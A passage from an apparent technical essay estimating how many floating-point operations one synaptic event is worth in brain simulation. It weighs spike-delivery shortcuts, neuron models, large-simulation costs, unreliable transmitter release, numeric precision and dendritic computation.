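Here tᵢ is the time when a spike arrives at synapse i, the sum runs over all the spikes that arrive, and δ stands for an instantaneous jump. The program no longer needs to store which synapse produced which part of the current.

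For example, suppose τ is 5 milliseconds. One synapse with a weight of 2 receives a spike at time zero, and another with a weight of 3 receives one 5 milliseconds later. If the program tracks the two currents separately, then at 10 milliseconds the first has fallen to 0.27 and the second to 1.10, for a total of 1.37. If it keeps only the total, the total falls from 2 to 0.74 in the first 5 milliseconds, jumps to 3.74 when the second spike arrives, and falls to the same 1.37 by 10 milliseconds.

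Each event again takes one addition. The decay takes one multiplication per tick for the whole neuron, because the program can calculate in advance what fraction of the current remains after a tick. The neuron with 1,000 synapses now needs 1,000 additions and 1,000 multiplications per second, or 2 FLOPs per event. By Sarpeshkar's figure, its synaptic currents would need 40,000 FLOP/s.

The same method works for a current that rises gradually before it falls. The program adds each weight to one shared variable, which decays and feeds a second one. Updating both takes four operations per tick, so simulating the neuron takes 5,000 FLOP/s, or 5 FLOPs per event, for the kind of second-order response Sarpeshkar describes. According to Brette and colleagues, virtually all the time courses in the literature can be written this way, with a few variables that decay between spikes and jump when one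 arrives. They describe delivering a spike as essentially adding a weight to a variable, and the number of operations this takes doesn't grow when the neuron model becomes more complicated.

Axons also delay spikes by different amounts. A program can handle this by listing each event under the time step when it is due, which adds one store and one retrieval per event but hardly any floating-point arithmetic.

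Synapses can share a variable only if their currents decay at the same rate. If a neuron has fast and slow synapses, the program needs one shared variable for each time constant. Three or four of these would add little computation, but if all 1,000 synapses had different time constants, the program would again need 1,000 variables.

The size of the jump also must not depend on the synapse's current state. At a saturating synapse it does, because many receptors are still occupied when a second spike arrives, so that spike opens fewer new channels. Brette and colleagues list saturating synapses as an exception to the shortcut, along with NMDA receptors, whose channels depend on the local voltage. Voltage dependence doesn't necessarily prevent sharing in a *point neuron*, a model neuron without dendrites that sums all its inputs in one place. All its synapses are at the same voltage, so the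 program can apply one correction to the total. In a neuron with dendrites, the voltage differs from branch to branch, so a single correction no longer works.

Outside these exceptions, a computer needs fewer than 40 FLOPs per event. Marblestone expected that a model could simplify the time course or leave it out. Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist Carlsmith consulted, also saw no need to include the details.

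### Deciding whether to fire

Adding up inputs is only useful if the program also checks whether the neuron fires, and these checks can take as much computation as the additions. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith interviewed, thought that firing decisions would be "in the noise", and the brain does have thousands of synapses for every neuron. But a simulation usually updates each neuron about 1,000 times a second, while the average synapse receives at most one spike a second.

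Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, counted the operations needed to simulate different point neurons. In the simplest, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the voltage leaks back towards rest, rises with input and resets when it crosses a threshold. This takes four operations per millisecond plus a comparison with the threshold. He considered it one of the worst models to use in simulations because, unlike many cortical neurons, it can't produce bursts of spikes, fire more slowly under constant input or delay its response to weak input.

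His own model follows the voltage v and a recovery variable u, which pulls the voltage back down:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

I is the input current, and a and b are constants that determine the type of neuron. When v reaches 30 millivolts, the program records a spike, resets v and increases u. With ticks of one millisecond, updating v takes eight operations and updating u takes four. Checking whether v has reached 30 takes one more, for a total of 13, the figure that Izhikevich gives. By changing the constants, he could reproduce all 20 firing behaviours on his list.

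The Hodgkin-Huxley model describes the opening and closing of the sodium and potassium channels that produce a spike. It has four equations, several of which contain exponentials. Counting each exponential as ten operations, Izhikevich estimated that simulating a tenth of a millisecond takes 120 FLOPs, or 1,200 per millisecond.

| Firing model | FLOPs per millisecond | FLOPs per event, for 1,000 events per second | FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons |
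|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 5 | 5 | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 13 | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1,200 | 1,200 | 10¹⁷ |

Even the simplest of these to compute takes more FLOPs than the 1,000 additions at the synapses. The neuron's own updates take the same number of FLOPs however many events it receives, so the FLOPs per event fall as events become more frequent. With 10,000 synapses at one spike per second, Izhikevich's model adds 1.3 FLOPs per event. With 1,000 synapses that each receive a spike every ten seconds, it adds 130. The number of FLOPs per event therefore depends partly on the network, so two people who agree about how synapses work can still get different numbers.

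Brette and colleagues express the same point as a formula. For N neurons with p synapses each, an average firing rate F and ticks of length dt, the cost per simulated second is

(cost of one neuron update × N/dt) + (cost of one delivery × F × N × p)

Delivering spikes takes more computation than updating neurons only if each neuron receives many spikes per tick, because one update takes more computation than one delivery. In one example, each neuron has 10,000 synapses, each synapse receives one spike per second and a tick lasts 0.1 milliseconds, so a neuron receives an average of one spike per tick. The neuron updates then probably take more computation than all the synapses together.

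Izhikevich's counts depend on how long a tick each model can use. Skocik and Long, in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, found that Izhikevich's model and the Hodgkin-Huxley model need similar amounts of computation when the ticks are short enough for accurate solutions, and that integrate-and-fire needs the least. If they are right, the choice between the two more realistic models affects the amount of computation far less than the ratio of 1,200 to 13 suggests. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) gives wide ranges even for a single model, from 4 to 40 FLOPs per millisecond for integrate-and-fire and from a few hundred to well over a thousand for Hodgkin-Huxley.

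Carlsmith cites work from 1998 which found that large networks of integrate-and-fire neurons, simulated with standard methods, synchronise correctly only with very short ticks, in some conditions around a thousandth of a millisecond. At that resolution, even the neuron model with the fewest operations per tick would need 5 million FLOP/s. But accuracy in these studies means how closely a simulation follows a set of equations, and a network may not need that to be useful. Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain models, typically uses integrate-and-fire neurons with one-millisecond ticks, and his networks can recognise handwritten digits.

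A program could also calculate less often whether a neuron fires. Christiano suggested collecting a neuron's inputs over many ticks and then calculating all its output spikes for that period at once. Sarpeshkar seems to have counted 1,200 FLOPs, the number needed to simulate one millisecond of the Hodgkin-Huxley model, only when a neuron fires. Divided among 1,000 outgoing synapses, that is 1.2 FLOPs per event. This looks too low, because a neuron also has to process its inputs when it doesn't fire.

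Another option is to update the neuron only when a spike reaches it. For an integrate-and-fire neuron with instantaneous jumps, the program calculates how far the voltage has leaked since the last event, adds the new weight and checks the threshold. If an exponential counts as ten operations, this takes about 15 FLOPs per event. The neuron with 1,000 events per second would then need 15,000 FLOP/s, compared with 6,000 if the program updates it every millisecond and adds the weights as they arrive. The method needs fewer operations than millisecond updates when spikes arrive less often. At 100 events per second, it needs 1,500 FLOP/s instead of 5,100.

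Carlsmith estimates that firing decisions across the brain take 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the same as his range for synaptic transmission. The low end assumes one FLOP per neuron every 10 milliseconds, as in a simple artificial network, and the high end assumes Hodgkin-Huxley neurons throughout, which he considers more than enough. He takes Izhikevich's model as a reasonable default. At 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, Izhikevich's model adds about 11 FLOPs to each event, so a point-neuron model with one addition per synapse uses around 12 FLOPs per event.

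### What large simulations spend

Large simulations can test this count of additions, but not whether the model describes real synapses well. A program performs one addition per synaptic event because its programmers chose a synapse model that needs only one.

The standard test for simulators is a model of a small piece of cortex. As *Constructive community race* (2025) explains, it represents four cortical layers with excitatory and inhibitory leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, so deciding whether a neuron fires takes about as little computation as it can. Researchers compare machines on this test by speed and by energy per synaptic event, neither of which translates directly into FLOPs.

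*Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) reports the current speed record, 22.7 times faster than real time. The simulation ran on four processors, the fewest that could hold the model in memory. Updating the neurons took the smallest share of the running time, and the rest was spent collecting spikes, exchanging them between processors and delivering them to synapses. This is consistent with the estimate that neurons need most of the arithmetic, because running time also depends on how long it takes to fetch data. A processor can update a neuron from data stored nearby, but to deliver a spike it has to find the right synapses and fetch their weights, which can take much longer than the addition itself.

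The same imbalance appears at the scale of the human brain. *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper about a whole-brain simulator, describes an earlier project, Digital Brain, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. If each synapse received one spike per second, one addition per spike would require about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in real time, half the rating of a single V100. Adding Izhikevich neurons would raise the total to about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or twelve V100s. Memory is a likelier reason for using thousands of processors, since at eight bytes per synapse the connections alone would fill about 380 terabytes, or 27 gigabytes on each processor.

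More detailed neuron models need far more arithmetic per synaptic event. *CerebroSim* also describes a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with 9 million biophysical neurons, 26 billion synapses and an estimated 7.31 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. This is about 800 million FLOP/s per neuron, nearly 700 times Izhikevich's figure for a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. If the simulation had run in real time, with one spike per second at each synapse, it would have used about 280,000 FLOPs per synaptic event. A slower run at the same firing rate would have used proportionally more. Very little of this arithmetic is likely to be adding weights. Most of it probably simulates what happens inside the cell after a spike arrives, because biophysical models usually divide a neuron into many small compartments and calculate the voltage and ion channels in each one.

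## Unreliable release and low precision: the case for much less than one

The one-addition model adds the full synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's input every time a spike arrives. At most real synapses, a spike often has no effect, and when it does, the size of the effect varies. Most arguments for a figure well below one FLOP start from this unreliability.

### How a synapse releases transmitter

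An axon's tip contains sacs of transmitter called vesicles. Some are docked at the active zone, a patch of membrane opposite the receiving neuron's receptors. A spike lets calcium into the tip, and a docked vesicle fuses with the membrane only if enough of that calcium reaches the proteins holding the vesicle in place. Few calcium channels open, they stay open for only about a millisecond, and the calcium spreads out quickly, so whether a particular vesicle fuses is largely a matter of chance.

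The *release probability* is the chance that a spike arriving at a synapse makes it release transmitter. Suppose that a synapse has N docked vesicles and each fuses with probability v, independently of the others. All of them fail with probability (1 − v)ᴺ, so the release probability is

p = 1 − (1 − v)ᴺ

*Local Design Principles at Hippocampal Synapses Revealed by an Energy-Information Trade-Off* uses this formula to model synapses in the hippocampus. If v is 0.1, a synapse with one docked vesicle releases transmitter on 10% of spikes, and a synapse with 24 docked vesicles does so on 92%. The number 24 comes from a synapse in a rat's hippocampus that Bartol, Bromer and colleagues reconstructed from electron microscope images (*Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, 2015). Individual synapses do vary this widely, with some releasing transmitter on less than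 10% of spikes and others on more than 90%.

Typical release probabilities are towards the lower end. *Synaptic Transmission* (Manwani and Koch) gives 0.1 to 0.4, based on experiments outside the living animal. *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* (Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham, 2020) gives 0.2 to 0.8 and adds that experiments in living animals point to the low end. Even with several vesicles docked, a typical cortical synapse releases at most one per spike. The junction between a nerve and a muscle is far more reliable because it has hundreds or thousands of active zones, though each is unreliable.

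The response to a release also varies, because vesicles contain different amounts of transmitter and the receptors open partly by chance. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Manwani and Koch tried standard deviations of 0.6 and 1 times the average response. Stricker (2002), in *Central Synaptic Integration*, reports that responses in the hippocampus vary little, and suggests that a neuron may be able to count the vesicles released onto it.

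### The noise of one event

Let p be the release probability, a the average size of a response when release occurs, and c its relative spread. The effect X of one synaptic event is zero with probability 1 − p. Otherwise it has average a and standard deviation ca. Therefore

average of X = pa

average of X² = pa²(1 + c²)

variance of X = pa²(1 + c²) − p²a²

Dividing the variance by the square of the average gives the squared relative noise:

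(1 + c²)/p − 1

With p = 0.25 and c = 0.3, the variance is 3.36 times the square of the average effect, so the standard deviation is 1.8 times the average effect. Release failures cause most of this variance. If every successful release produced a response of the same size, the variance would still be 3 times the square of the average effect.

Averaging over n independent events divides the squared noise by n. If the squared relative noise of one event is 3.36, reducing the relative error to 1/16, roughly the spacing between the values of a 4-bit number, takes 3.36 × 16², or about 860 events. An error of 1/256, which corresponds to 8 bits, takes about 220,000. A synapse that receives one spike per second would need 14 minutes to reach 4-bit precision and two and a half days to reach 8-bit precision.

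| Release probability (c = 0.3) | Squared relative noise | Events for an error of 1/16 | Events for an error of 1/256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 2,500 | 650,000 |
| 0.25 | 3.36 | 860 | 220,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.18 | 300 | 77,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 54 | 14,000 |

Manwani and Koch derive the same expression without the −1, because the number of spikes also varies at random in their model. With their expression, reducing the error to 1/16 takes about 1,100 spikes instead of 860.

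Successive events at one synapse aren't independent. A release uses up a vesicle, which makes the next release less likely, while leftover calcium makes it more likely. Bartol and colleagues note that synapses with a low release probability tend to become more effective during a burst of spikes, which shortens the averaging time, while those with a high probability tend to weaken, which lengthens it. Neither effect would make a single event nearly as accurate as an 8-bit operation.

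### How much information one event carries

The bits that an event transmits are another measure of its worth. Rusakov and colleagues divide time into slots of 10 milliseconds, each with one spike or none, and give a formula for how much information passes through an unreliable connection. If s is the chance that a slot contains a spike and p is the chance that the spike gets through, the information per slot is

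h(sp) − s × h(p)

where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether something with probability x happens.

For a synapse that receives one spike per second, s is 0.01. If every spike caused a release, the releases would carry 8.1 bits per spike. With a release probability of 0.25, they carry 1.7 bits per spike. Both figures are above one because spikes are rare, so a release considerably narrows down when a spike occurred. Shortening the slots to one millisecond raises the 1.7 bits to 2.5, so the estimate depends on how precisely the receiving neuron can use timing.

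Much less of this information reaches the neuron's output. In *The information efficacy of a synapse*, London, Schreibman and colleagues (2002) simulated a point neuron with 400 excitatory and 100 inhibitory synapses and measured how much information one excitatory synapse conveyed to the output. They compressed the record of the neuron's output spikes, as a computer compresses a file, first without the record of spikes at that synapse and then with it. The information conveyed is the number of bits that the synapse's record saved.

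The chosen synapse received 10 spikes per second, which contained 65 bits per second. An ordinary synapse conveyed almost none of that information. One with a brief response that peaked at 2.4 millivolts conveyed 0.53 bits per second, or about 0.05 per spike, and a very strong, fast one conveyed 18.2 bits per second, or 1.8 per spike. The method has errors of up to half a bit per second, so 0.53 is hard to distinguish from zero. The information was lost because hundreds of other inputs were acting on the same neuron. These simulated synapses never failed to release transmitter, and such failures would have reduced the information further.

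London and colleagues tested inputs of 2 to 12 millivolts in brain slices. They found that larger inputs conveyed more information, as the simulation predicted, but even the largest did not always make the neuron fire.

A simple limit explains why the figures for ordinary synapses are so low. If a neuron's inputs are independent, the information they each convey about its output can't add up to more than the output contains. Measured in 10-millisecond slots, the output of a neuron that fires once a second contains about 8.1 bits per second. If the neuron has 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second, the average incoming spike conveys at most 0.008 bits. Rusakov and colleagues recount a related argument by William Levy and Robert Baxter, who pointed out in 2002 that a neuron discards most of its input. The information lost to release failures is probably small by comparison.

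The 0.008-bit figure doesn't show that an event is worth only a tiny fraction of a FLOP, because a large calculation can transmit little information. An artificial unit that adds up 1,000 inputs and outputs only a one or a zero conveys at most 0.001 bits per input, but it still takes 1,000 additions.

The effect of unreliability also depends on how spikes carry information. Zador (1998), in *Impact of synaptic unreliability on the information transmitted by spiking neurons*, modelled a neuron driven by many independent, unreliable synapses. Giving each incoming axon several synapses made up for the failures, but only if the exact times of the output spikes carried information. If only the number of spikes in a long window mattered, more reliable transmission reduced the information in the output.

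### How precisely a synapse stores its strength

A synapse can have a precise average strength even if each transmission is very noisy, just as a coin can have a precise bias that no single toss reveals. The number of bits a synapse stores can therefore differ from the number it sends in one transmission.

Bartol and colleagues estimated the stored bits from anatomy. They reconstructed a block of rat hippocampus measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres, which contained 449 synapses. Most excitatory synapses there sit on spines, small knobs on the dendrite, and a stronger synapse generally has a spine with a larger head. The researchers looked for pairs of synapses that one axon had made on the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair would have received the same spikes and been exposed to much the same activity in the receiving neuron, so if activity determines strength, they should be equally strong.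 Any difference between them indicates how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength.

The block and samples from two other rats provided 17 such pairs. The relative spread within a pair, meaning the standard deviation of the two head volumes divided by their average, had a median of only 0.083. For synapses that one axon made on different dendrites, it was 0.39. Across all the spines, head volume varied by a factor of 60. The researchers then calculated how many levels fit into that range if neighbouring levels overlap by 31%:

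number of levels = log 60 / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

Storing one of 26 levels takes log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits.

This is a generous definition of a level, because an observer who measured one spine would assign it to the correct level only 69% of the time. Requiring 95% accuracy instead leaves about 14 levels, or 3.9 bits. The figure of 4.7 bits also requires synapses to be spread evenly across the levels, but most spines are small. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, which used a different method, found 2.7 to 2.8 bits for spine volume in the rat hippocampus. Its estimates across several groups of spines range from 1.9 to 3.4 bits, or about 4 to 10 distinguishable states.

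Head volume is also only a proxy for strength. Bartol and colleagues mention an earlier study of the neocortex that compared release probabilities where one axon made several contacts with the same cell. These probabilities varied about ten times as much as the spine volumes that Bartol and colleagues compared. If strengths in the neocortex also span a factor of 60, that much variability would leave only about four levels, or two bits, although some of the extra variability may come from the difficulty of measuring release.

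Some synapses may have even fewer levels. In 1998, Carl Petersen and colleagues strengthened what appeared to be single synapses in hippocampal slices and found that each jumped to its new strength in one step. A synapse with only two strengths would store one bit. But two fixed strengths are hard to reconcile with a sixtyfold range of spine sizes, and a synapse that makes one jump during an experiment may reach other levels over days. *Hebbian Wiring Plasticity Generates Efficient Network Structures for Robust Inference* also cites recordings in which strengths varied widely between synapses and stayed stable, which would let them store more than one bit.

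These estimates are most useful for estimating how much memory a simulated brain needs. *More than MACs* multiplies 4.7 bits by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and gets 59 to 590 terabytes. At 2.7 bits the range would be 34 to 340 terabytes, and at 32 bits it would be 400 to 4,000.

They are less informative about the value of one event, because no single event can reveal the stored strength. Bartol and colleagues used the formula above, without any variation in response size, to calculate how many spikes it takes to average out release failures until the relative spread falls to 0.083. It takes 145 spikes if the release probability is 0.5 and 1,306 if it is 0.1, which is about 2 and 22 minutes respectively at one spike per second.

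### The precision of a FLOP

A stored strength of two to five bits is far coarser than a standard 32-bit number but quite close in precision to the numbers that AI systems now use.

Bartol and colleagues found the same relative precision in small spines as in large ones, so each of their levels is about 17% larger than the one below. Floating-point numbers are spaced similarly, with gaps roughly proportional to their size. In a common 8-bit floating-point format, neighbouring values differ by about 7 to 12% over most of the range. An 8-bit number can represent a synaptic weight slightly more finely than the hippocampus seems to store it. A 4-bit number has only 16 values, which is too few for 26 levels but enough for the later estimate of 4 to 10.

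Shorter numbers save more circuitry in multiplication than in addition. A simple adder has one stage for each bit, so an 8-bit adder is about a quarter the size of a 32-bit one. A simple multiplier multiplies each bit of one number by each bit of the other. For whole numbers, this takes 1,024 one-bit products at 32 bits, 256 at 16 bits, 64 at 8 bits and 16 at 4 bits. Practical designs use shortcuts, and the transistor counts Carlsmith cites rise only about sevenfold between 8 and 32 bits.

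Shorter numbers also reduce the amount of data a chip has to move, which often matters more than the arithmetic. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites estimates that adding two 32-bit numbers uses about 20 femtojoules (20 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while fetching them from memory can use 64,000 times as much.

AI companies have taken advantage of low precision. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the multiplications when it trained its V3 model in 2024. In August 2025, OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with most of the weights stored in about 4 bits each. The same year, Nvidia researchers trained a language model with 12 billion weights, doing most of the multiplications in 4 bits. Nvidia's Blackwell chips perform 4-bit operations at about twice the rate of 8-bit ones.

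Even a single chip's rating depends heavily on precision. The V100, whose transistors Carlsmith counted, is rated at about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for multiplying 16-bit numbers, about 1.6 × 10¹³ for 32-bit arithmetic and half that for 64-bit arithmetic. Its 16-bit rating is about 16 times its 64-bit rating. Some low-precision chips work with whole numbers, so their operations aren't strictly FLOPs, though engineers routinely compare them with FLOPs.

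How far low precision reduces the FLOP value of a synaptic event depends on which FLOP is meant. A 5-bit adder is about 0.16 times the size of a 32-bit adder, which could justify a value of about 0.16 FLOPs per event if the FLOP is a 32-bit operation. If it is an operation on a 4-bit AI chip, there is no reason to go below one on these grounds.

### Only the sum has to be precise

Even 0.16 is probably too low, because a neuron adds up thousands of inputs, and the total can be much more accurate than the individual inputs. With p = 0.25 and c = 0.3, the relative error of the total is 18% for 100 excitatory events of equal average size, 6% for 1,000, and 2% for 10,000.

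A program that adds up many low-precision numbers also needs extra bits for the running total. The sum of 1,000 four-bit numbers can be as large as 15,000, which takes 14 bits to store. AI engineers face the same problem, so DeepSeek added up the products of its 8-bit multiplications at higher precision. If each event requires a 14-bit addition, the circuit needed is nearly half the size of a 32-bit adder, and low precision saves a factor of about two.

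Adding many events together improves accuracy less when excitation and inhibition nearly cancel. Suppose that 500 excitatory and 450 inhibitory events arrive together, each with an average effect of one unit. The average total is 50 units, but the noise from all 950 events adds up to a standard deviation of 56. Rusakov and colleagues note that, in modern theories of networks of spiking neurons, the average input usually stays below the threshold and random fluctuations make the neuron fire. If these theories are right, even the total may be quite imprecise. A program would still have to add all 950 events to find the total, unless it could predict it some other way.

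### Many neurons for one variable

Repetition is one way to predict the total. A single synapse needs 14 minutes to convey a value to within 1/16, but 860 neurons carrying the same value can convey it at once if each sends one spike. Manwani and Koch found that even a little repetition helps. In one of their examples, half of the time slots contain a spike and the release probability is 0.4. With no other source of noise, their formula gives 0.24 bits per slot for one synapse and 0.80 for five that carry the same spikes. Maass and Natschläger, in *A Model for Fast Analog Computation Based on Unreliable Synapses*, studied whole networks that work this way, in which the current activity of a pool of neurons represents each variable.

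If a program merges such a pool into one variable, as a rate model can, one addition replaces all 860 events, or about 0.001 FLOPs per event. If the brain used 220,000 events to convey a single 8-bit value, the figure would be about 0.000005. Repetition could lower the estimate by a factor of hundreds or thousands, while the choice of number format changes it by a factor of two to six.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Release failures at different synapses mostly are, but neurons in a pool also share inputs, so their firing tends to rise and fall together. If each neuron's contribution has squared noise σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the average over n neurons has squared noise

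σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

As n grows, the variance of the pool's average levels off at σ²ρ. With σ² = 3.36 and a correlation of 0.01, the error can't fall below 18% however many neurons the pool contains. Correlated errors make a pool less precise, but a program doesn't necessarily need more FLOPs to replace it.

A network can also be redundant when no two of its neurons are copies. Suppose 1,000 neurons all connect to one another through a million synapses, but their activity is always some mixture of ten fixed patterns. If the neurons respond in proportion to their inputs, a program can track only the strength of each pattern. Updating ten variables that all affect one another takes 100 multiply-accumulates, compared with a million for the full network. If the program also has to report every neuron's activity, it needs another 10,000.

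Real neurons have thresholds, so this shortcut is only approximate. Inferring it from recordings is also risky, because an animal that repeats a few movements in a simple task may use only a few of the activity patterns its brain can produce. In 2019, Carsen Stringer and colleagues showed mice thousands of natural images while recording about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex. The activity spread across very many dimensions, with no sharp cut-off. Even if activity on one task has only ten dimensions, other tasks may use the same synapses in different combinations, and a program that replaced the network with ten variables would lose the ability to do them.

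The argument that one synaptic transmission is worth hundreds of times less than one FLOP therefore depends on how much of the brain's activity is repetition, which nobody has measured for the whole brain.

### Why synapses might fail on purpose

A program can leave out release failures, by giving every event its average effect, if the failures are only a nuisance or mainly save energy. There is fairly good evidence that they mainly save energy.

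According to Rusakov and colleagues, Levy and Baxter found that release probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 convey the most information per release at reasonable output rates, which matches the range seen in experiments. If two spikes arrive in quick succession, a synapse can save energy by responding to only one, with twice the effect. *Enhancement of information transmission efficiency by synaptic failures* (2004) also found that the information per released vesicle can rise as failures become more common.

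Release failures also give receptors time to recover. *Synapse Geometry and Receptor Dynamics Modulate Synaptic Strength* estimates that if a synapse released transmitter at every spike in a 20-per-second train, each release would open only about six receptors. With a release probability of 0.2, each release would open about three times as many. The average per spike would fall from 6 to 3.6, so the synapse would keep 60% of its effect with a fifth of the releases.

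Experiments on the size of synaptic responses support the same conclusion. *Energy-Efficient Information Transfer by Visual Pathway Synapses* reports that larger currents would carry more information at a synapse that relays signals from the eye towards the cortex. But *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance* explains that information per joule was highest when currents were their natural size, both at this synapse and at the next one on the way to the cortex. These synapses seem to give up some information to save energy, so their reliability is a poor guide to how well a synapse could work.

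Schug, Benzing and Steger extended the argument from single synapses to whole artificial networks that had to solve a task, in *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* (2021). Random release, with probabilities adjusted by learning, made the networks more energy-efficient. The networks used most of their energy on a few important synapses, and protecting those synapses from change also helped the networks learn new things without losing old ones.

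### If the brain uses the noise

Noise could also contribute to the computation, in which case a program might have to reproduce it. Most simply, noise could push a weak signal over a threshold. Rusakov and colleagues simulated a neuron with 50 synapses that received spikes together and each had a release probability of 0.5. The neuron rarely fired when all the responses had the same size, but it fired fairly reliably when their sizes varied by 5%. However, making the neuron more excitable worked better, so the noise was only compensating for a threshold that was too high.

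The researchers think this may still be useful, because learning constantly changes the strength of synapses and no threshold stays ideal for long. Noise also makes a neuron's firing rate rise more gradually as its input increases, which changing the threshold can't do, so the neuron can respond to a wider range of inputs.

Bartol and colleagues suggest two other uses for this noise. Some algorithms estimate a quantity by drawing many random samples, which a set of noisy synapses could provide. The noise might also resemble dropout, in which engineers switch off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off once training is over. If release failures have the same purpose, a program that learns as the brain does would need them during training but not afterwards.

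Rusakov and colleagues also describe a more ambitious proposal, that synapses vary more when the brain has less evidence about how strong they should be. Other neurons could then use the variability as a measure of uncertainty. The measured variability partly fits this idea, but *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses* gives another explanation. The researchers trained an artificial network to classify inputs accurately while limiting the energy used to keep synapses reliable. The network developed the patterns of variability that the proposal predicts, although they hadn't designed it to represent uncertainty. The patterns alone therefore can't show that the brain uses variability in this way.

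If a program does have to reproduce the noise, each event takes more computation than in the one-addition model. Most directly, the program can draw a random number for each event, compare it with the release probability, and add the weight if release occurs. With a release probability of 0.25, this takes one comparison and an average of 0.25 additions, or 1.25 FLOPs if a comparison counts as one. Generating the random number takes several more operations, though mostly on whole numbers. Varying the size of each response requires a second random number. The total is still well below Carlsmith's high-end estimate of 100 FLOPs per event.

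The program can also add the noise to the total. It stores the average effect and variance for each synapse, keeps a running sum of each, and draws one random number per tick for the whole neuron. This takes two additions per event. The approximation works well if many events arrive within the time over which the neuron adds up its inputs. With one-millisecond ticks, the program draws 1,000 random numbers per second, which is one per event at 1,000 events per second and one for every ten events at 10,000. A single total works only if the neuron adds up all its inputs in one place. If separate stretches of dendrite respond to their own inputs, the program has to keep separate totals and draw separate random numbers for each stretch.

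## Dendrites: how much computation happens between the synapse and the cell body

Unlike a point neuron, a real neuron can have a different voltage in each branch of its dendrites, and a branch can respond to its own inputs before any signal reaches the cell body. A *dendritic nonlinearity* is any effect in a dendrite that makes the response to several inputs differ from the sum of the responses to each input alone.

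### How inputs on a branch affect one another

The simplest nonlinearity is saturation, which needs no special channels. An excitatory synapse opens channels that pull the voltage towards about zero millivolts, so less current flows as the voltage gets closer to zero. Suppose a branch rests at −60 millivolts, and one input opens channels with half the conductance of the membrane's own leak. The branch settles at −40 millivolts, a rise of 20. A second identical input brings it only to −30, so the two together produce a rise of 30 millivolts instead of 40. If they arrived on distant branches, they would hardly interfere.

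NMDA receptors have the opposite effect, letting one input strengthen another on the same branch. Many excitatory synapses have them alongside AMPA receptors, which open whenever transmitter binds to them. NMDA receptors also need the branch to be at a raised voltage, because at rest a magnesium ion plugs the channel. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) used a standard description of these receptors, in which a rise of 9 millivolts roughly doubles the number of conducting channels while most are still plugged. Their NMDA current took about 70 milliseconds to fade, compared with 3 for the AMPA current, so the second input can arrive tens of milliseconds after the first and still be strengthened.

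If enough NMDA channels open, their current raises the voltage, which unblocks more of them, and the branch's voltage jumps to a plateau, called an NMDA spike. Some branches also produce their own sodium or calcium spikes. Spikes from the cell body can also travel back up the dendrites, and if one coincides with strong input there, the neuron may fire a burst.

The order in which inputs arrive can also matter. In a simulated branch with nine synapses, the cell body's response depends on whether the inputs arrive in sequence from tip to base or from base to tip.

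The one-addition model can't represent any of this, because a sum doesn't depend on which branch the inputs arrive on or what order they arrive in. A program that includes these effects needs extra FLOPs, with estimates ranging from almost none to millions per event.

### Neurons as two-layer networks

A model can include dendrites with the least computation by dividing the neuron into sub-units. Each sub-unit adds up the inputs to one part of the dendritic tree and passes the total through a nonlinear function, often an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. The cell body adds up the results and applies a final function, which makes the model a small artificial neural network with two layers.

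Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel tested this idea in 2003 on a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell type of the cortex and hippocampus. Carlsmith reports that their two-layer network explained 94% of the variance in the neuron's responses to widely varied inputs, while a one-layer network explained 82%. Adding up the inputs and applying one nonlinearity therefore described the neuron fairly well, and including the sub-units explained two thirds of the remaining variance.

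Later work extended the idea to other cells and other parts of the dendritic tree. *Challenging the point neuron dogma* describes fast-spiking basket cells, which are inhibitory neurons, in the same way, with some dendrites that amplify their combined input and others that dampen it. *Tuft dendrites of pyramidal neurons operate as feedback-modulated functional subunits* used a simulated pyramidal neuron, stimulating two branches at a time with ten synapses on each, and tried to predict the neuron's firing rate. Some branches were near the cell body and others were in the tuft, the spray of branches at the far end of the main dendrite. A point neuron model failed to predict the firing rate in either region, but a two-layer model was sufficient in both.

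The interaction between inputs near the cell body and more distant ones can also be cheap to compute. *Nonlinear Dendritic Coincidence Detection for Supervised Learning* describes it with two input totals, I_p for the synapses near the cell body and I_d for the distant ones:

y = α σ(I_p − θ_p0) [1 − σ(I_d − θ_d)] + σ(I_d − θ_d) σ(I_p − θ_p1)

Here y is the firing rate, σ is a sigmoid, and the θs are thresholds, with θ_p0 higher than θ_p1. When the distant input is weak, the first term dominates, so the neuron needs strong nearby input to fire, and it fires at no more than a fraction α of its maximum rate. When the distant input is strong, the second term dominates, and weaker nearby input can drive the neuron to its maximum rate.

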